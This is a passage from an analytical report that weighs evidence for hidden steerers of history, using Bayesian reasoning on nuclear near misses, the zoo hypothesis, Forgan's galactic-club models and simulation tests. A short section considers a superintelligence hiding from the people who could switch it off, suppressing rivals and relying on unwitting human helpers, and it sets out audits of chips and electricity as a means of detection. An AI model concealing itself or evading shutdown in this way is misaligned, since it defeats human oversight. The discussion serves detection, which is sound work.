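| 50% | 5.3% | 0% | 5% | 10% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

A protector that prevents every such disaster can be detected from the top row. If the 10% baseline is right and historians can examine fifty separate periods, they should find about five survivable disasters, and the chance of finding none is about half a percent. Selection can't explain their absence, because people would have lived through all of them.

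If a protector waited and then saved some people, the record would show a catastrophe that should have killed everyone but didn't. The Toba eruption is the obvious candidate, since one speculative hypothesis holds that it reduced humanity to about a thousand people. But Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall point to archaeological evidence that communities in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption. Most of the great apes also show no sign of a population collapse at the time, so humans probably didn't need rescuing.

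The protector that prevents only fatal disasters is almost impossible to detect this way. Its column is nearly identical to the column for no protector, and measuring the small differences would take an enormous number of histories.

This comparison doesn't depend on who is right about the anthropic shadow, because it assumes only that somebody is alive to read the record, which both sides accept. It needs a baseline for disasters that people would survive. The Moon could provide one for asteroid impacts, because a protector that deflected asteroids from the Earth would have no obvious reason to spare the Moon. Selection would hide only the largest recent impacts on the Earth, while a protector might also have stopped those that would have destroyed only a city. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest using lunar craters to check for selection, but warn that scientists cannot yet date enough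 of them precisely, and that most of the large ones are about four billion years old.

The world wars already rule out a protector that prevents every disaster on that scale, but no nuclear war has happened since 1945. The fact that only survivors can study the record explains almost none of this absence. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall suppose, for illustration, that one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction. On that assumption, 999 of every thousand nuclear wars would leave survivors who remembered them. The absence of such a war must therefore be due to low risk, good luck or protection. To choose between these explanations, historians need to know how close each crisis came to disaster.

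## Whether the nuclear near misses needed more than luck

A *near miss* is an episode that could have become a catastrophe but did not. Nuclear weapons have produced many since 1945, and these are the escapes people most often cite as improbable luck. Selection by survival explains little of this record. Whether explaining it requires a protector therefore depends on how likely each episode was to end badly, which is hard to establish even for the famous ones.

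### Six incidents

In January 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One came down under its parachute and went through several of its arming steps. It did not explode because a low-voltage switch, which the crew had to operate from the cockpit, was still set to "safe". Parker Jones, a safety engineer at Sandia, the laboratory that helped to design the bomb, concluded in 1969 that this one switch had prevented a major catastrophe. The other bomb smashed into a muddy field, and the recovery team found its switch pointing to "arm", which engineers blamed on the impact.

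A defender of the design can say that the switch was there for this kind of accident, and it worked. But one Sandia engineer later recalled some thirty incidents in which switches of this type had operated by accident. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these incidents without knowing how many switches were in service and for how long. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report for the London institute Chatham House, mentions a 1957 military proposal that a hydrogen bomb should have less than one chance in ten million of exploding accidentally during its lifetime. Nobody had measured whether the bombs met this target.

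On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear weapon. Washington had told Moscow about the practice charges, but nobody had told the submarine's officers, who had lost contact with Moscow and didn't know whether war had begun. According to Lewis and colleagues, three senior officers had to agree before B-59 could fire a nuclear torpedo.

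The story that its captain, Valentin Savitsky, wanted to fire comes from Vadim Orlov, who was on board and whose recollections Mozgovoi (2002) published in *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots*. Orlov remembered Savitsky shouting that they would blast the Americans, then controlling his anger, consulting Vasili Arkhipov and Ivan Maslennikov, and deciding to surface. Arkhipov's part in the story soon grew. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*, a news report from a conference that October, credits a third officer with stopping the attack and quotes Thomas Blanton, a historian of the crisis, as saying that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world".

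Yet *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) calls Orlov's account controversial. Other submarine commanders doubted it and thought an accident more likely than a deliberate launch. Savitsky could not respond because he had died before Mozgovoi started writing (*Book reveals harrowing moments in missile crisis*, Southeast Missourian). Historians also disagree on whether B-59 carried one nuclear torpedo or three. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) gives two versions of the incident. In one, Arkhipov refuses to permit a launch that Savitsky wants. In the other, he helps calm Savitsky down, and the submarine never comes close to firing.

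The next two incidents began at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America. On 9 November 1979 a training tape that simulated a Soviet attack got into the live warning system. Officers checked their radars, which showed no missiles. On 3 June 1980, in the account that Lewis and colleagues give, General William Odom telephoned President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at 2:26 in the morning to report 220 Soviet missiles. He soon corrected the figure to 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute from telling Carter when Odom rang again to say that no other warning system had detected anything. A computer chip had failed. (Accounts differ on whether these calls belong to the 1980 alarm or the one in 1979.)

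In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, who was covering another officer's shift, was supposed to tell his superiors about the attack at once. He thought that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he noticed that the system had not detected their trails, so he reported a false alarm. He waited 15 to 20 minutes to find out whether he was right. He later suggested that the satellite had picked up reflected sunlight.

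Lewis and colleagues rely largely on interviews that Petrov gave in 2004. They accept that one of his superiors might have reached the same conclusion. They also cite Valery Yarynich, a Soviet general who had worked on nuclear command, as saying that such alarms were frequent.

On 25 January 1995 scientists in Norway launched a large research rocket to study the northern lights. On Russian radar it resembled an American missile fired from a submarine. The Norwegian government had announced the launch in a letter five weeks earlier, but apparently nobody told the radar operators. Within minutes President Yeltsin had in front of him one of the three briefcases used to authorize a nuclear launch. He spoke by phone with General Mikhail Kolesnikov for several minutes, until they could see that the rocket would land outside Russia. Kolesnikov told the press that the Norwegians had given no precise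 time, though their letter did specify a period of nearly four weeks, the launch site and the expected landing area. Historians do not know how seriously Yeltsin considered launching.

### Thirteen escapes

Lewis and colleagues list thirteen incidents of near nuclear use from 1962 to 2002, including B-59, the two NORAD alarms, Petrov's alarm and the Norwegian rocket. They leave out accidents with weapons, so Goldsboro is not on the list. *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Lewis and Aghlani, 2016) lists twelve. Baum and colleagues collect 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war, including the Second World War, which did end in nuclear attacks. Anyone compiling such a list chooses after the fact from an unknown number of episodes.

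If each of the thirteen near misses independently had the same probability $p$ of ending in nuclear use, an unsteered world would escape all of them with probability $(1-p)^{13}$. A perfect protector would make escape certain, so the Bayes factor in its favour is $1/(1-p)^{13}$. The last column shows the updated belief of an observer who began with odds of 1 to 999 on such a protector.

| Risk in each incident | Chance of escaping all 13 | Bayes factor | Final odds on a protector |
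|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.88 | 1.14 | 1 to 877 |
| 10% | 0.25 | 3.9 | 1 to 254 |
| 50% | about 1 in 8,000 | about 8,200 | 8 to 1 |

The thirteen escapes could therefore be almost no evidence of intervention or nearly conclusive evidence of it, depending on the assumed chance that each incident would otherwise have led to war. Describing each incident as a coin toss between peace and war already assumes odds that make luck an unlikely explanation for all thirteen.

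An observer who doesn't know the baseline has to average over the rows instead of using only the bottom one. If 1%, 10% and 50% seem equally likely, the average chance of escape is about 38% and the factor is only 2.7. An observer who gives the 1% figure at least a one-in-three chance must expect an unsteered world to escape at least 29% of the time, so the factor cannot exceed about 3.4, however dangerous the other possibilities are.

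The incidents were also not equally dangerous. If twelve carried a 1% risk of war and one carried a 50% risk, the factor would be about 2.3, mostly because of the 50% incident. One thoroughly documented near miss would be better evidence than a dozen vague ones. Nor were the incidents independent. Four of the thirteen happened in October and November 1962, under the same two leaders, both of whom wanted to avoid war. If those four count as a single trial, the factor in the bottom row falls from about 8,200 to 1,024.

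The table also assumes that a protector would let as many incidents happen as would occur by chance. This is doubtful, because a protector could have kept the faulty chip from reaching NORAD, which would have been safer and less likely to attract notice than stepping in afterwards. Suppose that an unsteered world would have had thirteen incidents on average, and that a protector would have prevented half of them. Exactly thirteen incidents would then be about 0.08 times as likely with a protector as without one. If each incident carried a 10% risk, combining this factor with the one for surviving all thirteen gives about 0.3, which makes the near misses evidence *against* a protector.

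### Estimates of the risk

A better baseline would come from breaking an incident into steps and estimating each one. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, do this for *inadvertent* war between the United States and Russia, in which one side wrongly believes that it is under attack and launches what it takes to be a counterattack. Suppose that false alarms of kind $i$ occur $x_i$ times a year, and that such an alarm leads to war only if several further things go wrong, with probabilities $p_{i1}$, $p_{i2}$ and so on. The yearly rate of inadvertent war is then

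$$\lambda=\sum_i x_i\prod_j p_{ij},$$

and the probability of at least one such war in $t$ years is $1-e^{-\lambda t}$.

When one kind of sensor showed a possible attack, NORAD officers held a conference to check it. If a second kind of sensor also showed one, they held another conference to assess the threat. They called a third, with the president, only if they were highly confident that the attack was real, and the president would then decide whether to launch. The yearly figures that Barrett and colleagues use add up to 999 first-stage conferences and six second-stage conferences from 1977 to 1983. As far as anyone knows, the United States has never held a third-stage conference. Barrett and colleagues treat Petrov's alarm as roughly equivalent to the second stage and the Norwegian rocket as the only known case of the third.

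Their estimates cover a huge range. These are the results when they allow for launches in calm periods as well as crises, with the implied chance of getting through the 37 years from 1975 to 2012:

| Estimate | Yearly probability of inadvertent war | Chance of 37 years without one | Bayes factor for a perfect protector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of 90% range | 0.02% | 99% | 1.01 |
| Median | 0.9% | 72% | 1.4 |
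| Mean | 2% | 47% | 2.1 |
| High end of 90% range | 7% | 7% | 15 |

The last two columns come from simple arithmetic on their estimates. Even the highest estimate gives a factor of only 15. If leaders would never believe a warning in calm times, the median falls to 0.3% a year. Martin Hellman, an engineer, used a different method to estimate the risk of deterrence failing from any cause, and got about 1% a year. In 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and forecasters with strong track records for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people by 2045. The median answer was 5% among the specialists and 1% among the forecasters.

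The weakest number in the model by Barrett and colleagues is the probability that a leader would launch after a convincing false warning. No leader ever has, so the model starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then adjusts for the known cases. After $n$ cases without a launch, the average probability is $1/(n+2)$. With the Norwegian rocket as the only case, that is one in three. Hardly anybody would have guessed that Yeltsin was that likely to launch. The figure reflects how little anyone knows, and Barrett and colleagues say the method is better at giving a range than a best estimate.

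This method also can't test for a steerer, because its baseline comes from the outcomes that the steerer is supposed to have changed. If something calmed Yeltsin down, his restraint isn't evidence of how a leader would behave without interference. Barrett and colleagues check their model in a similar way, by noting that 37 years without an inadvertent war are a statistical reason to reject a yearly probability above about 8%. That reasoning is sound if nobody was interfering, but a perfect protector would have prevented an inadvertent war for those 37 years however dangerous the world was.

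Baum and colleagues identify 14 routes to nuclear war but do not estimate its probability, because experts disagree about how close each past incident came to war. RAND, an American research institute, found that the United States did not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

### Luck, caution and design

Historians and political scientists have argued about the same record without considering a hidden agent. Kenneth Waltz held that deterrence, the fear of nuclear retaliation, makes nuclear war extremely unlikely. Bruno Tertrais argued in 2017 that no incident since the Second World War has come close to causing one. Scott Sagan thinks that the world has depended a good deal on luck, as does Benoît Pelopidas, who co-wrote the Chatham House report.

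The case for design rests on redundancy in the warning system. NORAD's 999 first-stage alarms led to six at the second stage and none at the third because officers compared different kinds of sensor. In 1980, the seemingly extraordinary timing of Odom's last call, which reached Brzezinski with a minute to spare, was not the only thing preventing a launch. If the call had come two minutes later, Carter would have heard about an attack that the other sensors were not showing, and a launch would have required him to order one anyway.

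Sagan answers that safeguards can fail together or create dangers of their own. NORAD's false alarm came from a tape used to train people to recognize an attack. Another example comes from the missile crisis. On the day of the B-59 confrontation, an American U-2 spy plane strayed over Siberia and Soviet fighters chased it. The two American interceptors sent to escort it home carried nuclear missiles instead of their usual ones because of the crisis alert. Sagan found that the pilots' discipline was the only remaining control over those weapons.

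Deterrence helps to explain why officers distrust alarms. Petrov did not believe that the Americans would attack with only five missiles, which would only provoke retaliation. That scepticism weakens in a crisis. NORAD reportedly gave equal weight to satellites, radar and intelligence about how likely an attack was, and any two of these could justify high confidence. If a crisis had already made an attack look likely, a single false signal from satellites or radar might have seemed like confirmation.

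The serious false alarms of 1979 and 1980 happened outside any crisis on the scale of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, but this is not very surprising. If a crisis on that scale happens about once in fifty years and lasts up to thirty days, a false alarm at a random moment has at most about a 1 in 600 chance of falling inside one. Alarms are not entirely random, though, because forces on alert move more weapons and make more mistakes. During the Cuban crisis, according to Baum and colleagues, a launch alarm sounded where an intruder alarm should have.

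Another explanation is people's reluctance to use nuclear weapons, which appears repeatedly in the record. In November 1962 Gervase Cowell, a British intelligence officer in Moscow, received a spy's prearranged signal that a Soviet attack was imminent. He guessed that the Soviets had caught the spy and learned the code, and did not pass the warning on. In 1973, according to an Israeli official's aide, Prime Minister Golda Meir refused her defence minister's request to prepare a nuclear demonstration. Lewis and colleagues conclude that individuals have several times "saved the day", often by disobeying the rules.

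Pelopidas calls an escape lucky if it did not depend on the practices meant to control the weapons, or if it happened even though those practices failed. Petrov's decision was lucky in that sense, since no procedure guaranteed that the right person would be on duty. But an outcome can be outside anyone's control and still be very likely. If nine officers in ten would have doubted the alarm, Petrov's judgement would still not be the result of the rules, but it wouldn't take a steerer to explain it. An escape is evidence for a steerer only if it was improbable, which is a stronger claim than Pelopidas makes.

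Retellings usually leave out this difference because they end with the person who said no. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all officers in Petrov's position would have passed on the warning, that their superiors would have believed one such warning in ten, and that the leaders would have launched in response to one in ten of those. The risk of war that night would then have been only 1 in 200, even with Petrov's decision as uncertain as a coin toss. To say that one man saved the world is to assume that the last two proportions were 100%.

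Exaggeration in the retelling is only part of the explanation. In *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, Savranskaya (2005) drew on eyewitness interviews and newly declassified documents, and concluded that unreliable communications and failing equipment might have led Soviet commanders to consider using nuclear torpedoes more than once. American forces didn't know about this danger, which shows that secrecy can make history look safer than it was.

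### What archives could still show

Some of the disagreement is about facts that somebody may have written down. The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington that publishes declassified documents, is still waiting for Russian files on Operation Kama, the submarines' mission to Cuba. Those files might show what Savitsky's orders allowed and what he reported when he got home. No documents have emerged on how the Soviet leadership reacted to Able Archer, a November 1983 NATO exercise that rehearsed using nuclear weapons. A Soviet general who worked in the General Staff at the time denied that anybody there expected an attack, but British defence intelligence staff thought the Soviet reaction was unprecedented. Almost nothing is public about incidents in China or North Korea.

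Counts of false alarms would be more useful than another dramatic story. NORAD has not released its figures since the mid-1980s, and the Soviet ones remain secret. If Petrov's colleagues dismissed a hundred similar alarms, his decision was routine, and the $1/(n+2)$ rule would put the average probability of an officer passing such an alarm up the chain of command at about 1%. If his was the only such alarm, the probability would be one in three.

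A believer in a steerer could reply that it had arranged all hundred dismissals. The most valuable records therefore come from events in which a protector would have had nothing to prevent. Tests of the Goldsboro switch would show how often it closes under the shocks of a crash, and investigators could compare that rate with its behaviour in real crashes. This comparison would apply the stakes test to a single component. Armed forces have also run drills in which some participants thought the warning was real. From records of how many of them obeyed an order to launch, historians could estimate human caution without relying on how any real crisis turned out.

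## Whether hidden watchers could stay hidden

A hidden agent that has only watched so far has not affected the outcome of any crisis, so people would have to detect the watching itself. Astronomers have argued for fifty years about whether extraterrestrial watchers could escape notice, and many of their arguments apply to other hidden watchers.

Crawford (2026) estimates in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* that the Galaxy's rocky planets are about 7 billion years old on average, which could give civilisations elsewhere a head start of some 2.5 billion years on ours. At a tenth of the speed of light, a ship would cross the Galaxy in about a million years. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Search for Technosignatures* that a long-lived civilisation could have made the crossing 4,500 times since the Earth formed. Yet nobody has found convincing evidence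 of a visit. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked in 1950 where everybody was.

John Ball's zoo hypothesis of 1973 proposed that aliens know about us and have set the Earth aside as a kind of nature reserve. *Aliens on Earth. Are reports of close encounters correct?* (2012) describes several versions Ball considered. The watchers might forbid all entry, let a few scientists study us discreetly, allow some dabbling in human affairs, or treat the whole Earth as a laboratory. In the last two versions, they would be steering events.

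Martyn Fogg's interdict hypothesis (1987) offers a motive for staying hidden. According to Lane (2025), in *The extraterrestrial hypothesis*, Fogg thought that advanced species would value information above everything else. Contact would make human culture more like the visitors' and so spoil what made it worth studying. James Deardorff suggested in the 1980s that the watchers might deliberately allow leaks in their embargo on contact. They would let a few people see things that scientists were bound to dismiss, so that the public could slowly get used to the idea.

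In Stephen Baxter's planetarium hypothesis (2001), the watchers fake the sky itself, and astronomers see an empty universe because somebody wants them to. Baxter used quantum physics and thermodynamics to estimate the cost. A perfect fake around our present civilisation would take a culture that commanded the energy of a whole galaxy. No conceivable machine could maintain one around a human culture a hundred light years across, so people could test the idea by travelling. (A wholly computed world, in which the people are part of the computation too, is a different proposal.)

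### One dissenter is enough

The zoo hypothesis requires every civilisation watching us to stay hidden, because a single message or spacecraft would end the secrecy. If each civilisation had a 1% chance of ever breaking the silence, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would keep quiet would be about 37% for a hundred civilisations and less than 1% for five hundred. The inputs are invented, but the calculation shows why the hypothesis depends on something that makes civilisations behave alike.

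Hair (2011), in *Temporal dispersion of the emergence of intelligence*, considers whether the first civilisation could have set the rules for all later ones. He assumes that the dates at which civilisations arise follow a bell curve. The earliest falls far out in the tail, so in his model it might have the Galaxy to itself for up to 300 million years. It could then be present when the next civilisation arose and pass on its customs, which that civilisation would pass on in turn.

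Forgan (2011), in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, objects that customs can't travel faster than light. He scattered between 100 and 10,000 civilisations at random around a ring 23,000 to 29,000 light years from the centre of the Galaxy and gave them arrival dates from Hair's bell curves. For each civilisation and its successor he calculated

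$$H=c^2(\Delta t)^2-d^2,$$

where $\Delta t$ is the time between their arrivals, $d$ is the distance between them and $c$ is the speed of light. If $H$ is negative, the successor develops radio astronomy before any message can reach it. For example, a civilisation that arises 10,000 years after its predecessor and 30,000 light years away has 20,000 years in which to form its own views on contact. Forgan reports that $H$ kept switching between positive and negative in every version, so the chain of custom broke repeatedly.

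This claim seems right for a crowded galaxy but too strong for a sparse one. Light crosses the ring in under 60,000 years. A hundred civilisations spread over billions of years would typically arise tens of millions of years apart, which leaves plenty of time for a message to travel from one to the next. By a rough calculation from Forgan's assumptions, distance would break at least one link in only about 6% of such galaxies. With 10,000 civilisations, it would break several hundred links.

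The greater difficulty in a sparse galaxy is that the first civilisation must still exist when the second appears. *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?* (Forgan, 2016) includes this condition in its second model, where each civilisation has a lifetime and two belong to the same group only if a message can arrive in time and both are alive to communicate. When civilisations lasted 100,000 years on average and their arrival dates had a standard deviation of 100 million years, each formed its own group until there were more than 300 civilisations. When the standard deviation was a million years, more than a thousand civilisations formed about three groups.

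With 500 civilisations, a single galactic club formed only if they lasted at least 250,000 years on average. Overall, Forgan concludes that a single club needs even longer lifetimes, of several million years, and arrivals no more than a few million years apart. Arrivals that close together would be a remarkable coincidence in a galaxy some 13 billion years old. Even a very ancient civilisation that outlived the others did not unite them.

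Civilisations that receive a message need not obey it, so even one connected group might disagree about contact. But separate groups could later meet and negotiate a common rule, or the strongest could impose one. Forgan thinks a galaxy-wide ban would most likely have resulted from political or military pressure. He also allows that the Earth may instead lie in a region where the local group prefers silence. A local group could turn away ships, but it would have trouble hiding distant civilisations from our telescopes unless it also faked what we see in the sky.

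### A single keeper

Much of this difficulty disappears if there is only one watcher. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) notes that some objections to the zoo hypothesis lose force if the Earth lies in a zone controlled by one extraterrestrial civilisation. A single superintelligence on Earth would have even less difficulty, because it would need no treaty and its parts could communicate almost instantly, since light takes about a seventh of a second to go round the planet.

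A hidden superintelligence would again risk exposure if it had a rival. The rival might notice interventions that no historian could, and might reveal them to turn people against the first superintelligence. This gives a secret steerer a strong reason to prevent rivals, as Tegmark's Gatekeeper does. But a rival might also keep quiet for fear of exposing itself. Lane describes an extraterrestrial version, the *dark forest* hypothesis, named after a novel by Liu Cixin. Under this hypothesis, every civilisation hides because any other might destroy it without warning. They don't need to agree to stay silent, because each can work out the danger for itself.

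Copies of a superintelligence are less likely than rivals to reveal the secret, as long as they stay alike. If a hundred copies each have a 1% chance of revealing it but always make the same decision, the secret has a 99% chance of surviving, compared with 37% for a hundred independent agents with the same individual risk. Copies that work on different tasks and learn different things may stop agreeing. Copies around other stars would find it hard to coordinate, because sending a question to a copy a thousand light years away and getting a reply takes two thousand years.

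Human accomplices are probably the weakest point. Suppose a steerer relies on fifty people, and each has a one in a thousand chance per year of revealing the secret with proof. The probability that nobody does so in thirty years is about 22%. If no such proof has appeared, this counts against a steerer with fifty informed accomplices by a Bayes factor of about 0.22. It hardly counts against one whose helpers don't know whom they work for, and a machine that can pay people and email them could presumably find plenty of such helpers. An accomplice who talks without proof also does little damage to the secret, because plenty of people already make such claims. Deardorff's leaky embargo also relies on unproven disclosures doing little damage.

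### Why anyone would hide

The astronomer Ben Zuckerman thinks the zoo hypothesis fails even if only one civilisation runs the zoo, because extraterrestrials would have arrived long before there was anyone to hide from. In *Why SETI Will Fail* (2019), Zuckerman points out that oxygen built up in the Earth's atmosphere about two billion years ago, and that a good space telescope could have detected it from another star. Millions of Sun-like stars have since passed within a few hundred light years of us. A curious civilisation around any of them would have sent an expedition and settled wherever was convenient, without trying to hide. Its equipment would have been easy to see in the Solar System by the time people invented telescopes. In *'Oumuamua Is Not a Probe Sent to our Solar System* (2021), Zuckerman adds that the hypothesis makes humans the centre of everyone's attention, the kind of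 assumption astronomers have learned to distrust.

Lane replies that critics haven't considered enough motives. Whatever else a civilisation wants, it will want to survive and to gather information. It would therefore study inhabited planets for possible threats, and do so secretly, because a target that knew of the spying could interfere with it or learn from the spies' technology. On Lane's account, such watchers would leave a planet alone while it was informative and harmless, and act against it once it became dangerous.

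This gives visitors a reason to hide from people, but it only partly answers Zuckerman, whose argument concerns the billions of years before people existed. Visitors who expected intelligent life to evolve might have been careful from the start, or have removed their traces later. Both are possible, but each adds an assumption that the evidence doesn't otherwise require. Lane's theory also predicts that astronomers will hear nothing, but they would hear nothing in an empty galaxy too, so the lack of signals can't favour the theory.

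A superintelligence that people built, by contrast, would have an obvious motive to hide, because people would be around it from its first day and some of them could switch it off. But hiding would be difficult, because it would begin in a laboratory and have to conceal a past that engineers had seen and that had left traces in logs and electricity bills.

### What a search could exclude

Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2011), in *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System*, distinguish two forms of the zoo hypothesis. In the untestable form, an advanced civilisation deliberately hides itself. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu compare belief in this form to faith, because nobody can set limits on the methods such a civilisation might use. In the testable form, probes one to ten metres across are in the Solar System and make no effort to hide, but people haven't looked closely enough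 to notice them.

For the testable form, they calculate how much an unsuccessful search should reassure us. Let $\Theta$ be the odds, before the search, that a region contains no probes, and let $s$ be the share of it that people have searched finely enough to see one. If they have found nothing, the probability that there are no probes is

$$P(\text{none})=\frac{\Theta}{\Theta+1-s}.$$

The table uses their estimates of $s$ and starts from even odds.

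| Region | Share searched by 2011 | Probability of no probes |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 70% to 100% | 77% to 100% |
| Moon | at most 50% | at most 67% |
| Mars | at most 10% | at most 53% |
| Asteroid belt and beyond | at most 0.1% | 50% |

The last figure is the starting assumption, because almost nobody has looked there. Even the estimate for the Earth leaves out the deep ocean and everything underground. As of 2026, Vidal and colleagues think people have barely begun to search systematically. The Earth is also a poor place to look for signs of old visits, because erosion and the movement of the continents destroy them. Artefacts more than about four million years old are unlikely to turn up, and all the pollution from our own industrial age would fit into about a centimetre of sediment.

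The zoo hypothesis has a testable form only because that form drops the assumption that the watchers hide, which was the point of the hypothesis. But there could also be an intermediate case, in which watchers try to hide and sometimes fail. If a complete search had a one in ten chance of finding a hidden probe, finding nothing would give a Bayes factor of 0.9 for a hidden probe versus none, which is weak evidence against one.

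Lane expects occasional failures, because any mind that has to decide quickly must take shortcuts, which lead to mistakes. He thinks a few reports of unidentified objects in the sky may result from such mistakes. Investigators have found ordinary explanations for perhaps 95% of the reports, and he is right that this doesn't prove the rest have ordinary explanations too. However, poor photographs and missing data would leave some reports unexplained whether or not anybody was watching us, so a small remainder is roughly what both hypotheses predict. Crawford also sees no logical connection between unexplained sightings and extraterrestrials.

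Crawford describes another way to look for watchers who hide well. A civilisation that works in space produces debris, and light from its star pushes the finest specks into interstellar space. Watchers could remove their own probes from the Solar System, but they may be unable to stop dust that other civilisations shed long ago. Grains of unusual alloys about a thousandth of a millimetre across might therefore be in the Moon's soil. Researchers call them Arkhipov particles, after Arkhipov, who suggested the idea in the 1990s.

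The dust matters because of a 2024 argument by Crawford and Dirk Schulze-Makuch that the choice is "the zoo hypothesis or nothing". On the most optimistic assumptions, one technological civilisation arises in the Galaxy each year. Even if each lasts only a thousand years, about ten billion have existed so far. None took over the Earth, or we would not be here. Crawford concludes that either such civilisations stay hidden deliberately or there have been very few of them. He leans towards "nothing", since he sees no reason why many civilisations would all follow the same rule of staying hidden.

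*Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011) mentions another possibility, that civilisations expand too slowly to have reached us, perhaps because rapid growth exhausts their resources. Every civilisation might also die out before it learns to travel between the stars. But suppose that Crawford's two options are the only ones, and that the zoo has a 10% probability. Suppose also that, if civilisations had been common, a careful search of lunar soil would have an 80% chance of finding debris. Finding none would then lower the probability of the zoo to about 2%, while finding some would rule out "nothing".

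This test works even against watchers who never make a mistake, because it measures how many possible watchers there have been. For a machine on Earth, the nearest equivalent would be an inventory of computer chips and electricity. If auditors could account for nearly all of both, a hidden superintelligence would have to run on the small amount left over, or inside systems that their owners believe are doing something else.

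### Inviting the watchers to answer

People could also ask any hidden watchers to reveal themselves. *A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis* (de Magalhães, 2015) suggests broadcasting an invitation on ordinary radio and television, since anyone watching us has probably been listening to our broadcasts and can understand them. The message would say that we know about the zoo hypothesis, want to talk, and may need help to survive. The watchers could reply on the same frequencies. Many scientists oppose sending messages into space in case something hostile hears them, but this one would go only to listeners who already know where we are, and it would cost very little.

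De Magalhães writes that silence may mean that no one is listening, that the watchers missed the message, or that they received it and chose not to answer. He accepts that silence would not refute the hypothesis. If watchers would have a 5% chance of answering such an invitation, silence multiplies the odds that they exist by 0.95. Repeating the broadcast would add little evidence, because watchers who ignored it once for a settled reason would ignore it again. They may be waiting for humanity to reach some milestone, such as faster travel, sustainable development or international unity, which Baum and his co-authors mention.

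If hidden watchers exist, their silence after a request for help would be better evidence of their character than their silence before one. Until somebody asks, they can tell themselves that they are respecting our independence, but staying silent after that is a refusal. De Magalhães remarks that this would need some justification if we ever met them, and it would count against the benevolence of a hidden superintelligence in the same way.

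A reply would be much easier to interpret than silence, as long as it contained something no hoaxer could produce. If a steerer replied, it could list its past interventions, and historians could then check those episodes instead of the whole of history.

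## Whether a simulated world could be told from an unsimulated one

If the whole world is a computation, whoever runs it could change any event and every document, instrument reading and memory that people might use to discover the change. A simulator would therefore be the hardest kind of steerer to detect. But a simulator who started the program and never intervened wouldn't be steering events, so proof of a simulation wouldn't by itself be proof of steering.

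In *Reality+* (2022), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes perfect simulations from imperfect ones. A perfect simulation reproduces an unsimulated world exactly, so its inhabitants observe what they would observe in that world, and the Bayes factor is always 1. An imperfect simulation contains shortcuts or errors that its inhabitants might notice. Chalmers concludes that people could find evidence of an imperfect simulation but could never rule out a perfect one. Physicists' proposed tests therefore look for particular flaws, and each depends on a guess about why the simulators would have left that flaw.

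### A grid beneath space

Physicists already simulate very small pieces of the world. To calculate the strong nuclear force, which holds protons and neutrons together, they replace continuous space with a grid of points less than a femtometre apart. A femtometre is $10^{-15}$ metres, a little over half the width of a proton. In *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012) ask what we would see if our universe were simulated on a cubic grid of this kind with the method that needs the least computation.

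A more energetic particle has a shorter wavelength, and a grid can't represent waves much shorter than the distance $b$ between its points. The highest possible energy is therefore roughly

$$E_{\max}\approx\frac{\hbar c}{b},$$

where $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant and $c$ is the speed of light. A cubic grid also has special directions, since its points are closer together along the edges of the cubes than along their diagonals. Near the highest energy, how a particle behaves would depend on which way it was travelling.

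The best place to look for such a grid is in cosmic rays, particles from space that reach energies of about $10^{20}$ electronvolts. A coarse grid would not allow such energies, so Beane and colleagues conclude that the spacing is at most about $10^{-12}$ femtometres, roughly a trillionth of the width of a proton. If the spacing is close to that limit, the most energetic cosmic rays should arrive unevenly across the sky, in a pattern with the symmetry of a cube. *Constraints, observations, and experiments on the simulation hypothesis* (Neukart, Indset and colleagues, 2022) reports the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder's statement that searches for signs of step-by-step natural laws have found nothing.

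This doesn't rule out a finer grid. Very energetic protons lose energy when they collide with the microwave radiation left over from the Big Bang, so few reach us with enough energy to reveal one. Beane and colleagues estimate that the computing needed for such calculations grows as $1/b^6$, so a grid ten times finer would need about a million times as much. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) points out that people inside a simulation can't know whether that much computing is large or trivial to whoever runs it.

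Better programming would hide a grid too. Physicists already correct their own simulations for many of the errors a grid causes, and Beane and colleagues think only the very earliest simulations of a universe would lack such corrections. But they also think a finite computer needs some spacing between its points, so discovering the simulation is always possible in principle. In this report's terms, a simulation on a very fine grid would be practically but not exactly indistinguishable from an unsimulated world.

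A failed search is stronger evidence against a simulation if more simulators would be careless. If one in twenty possible simulations would have shown a visible grid, finding none lowers the odds that we live in a simulation by only 5%. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* argues that simulations needing few resources should outnumber those needing many, and may control their errors less well. If so, the share with visible errors is larger and the failed search counts for more.

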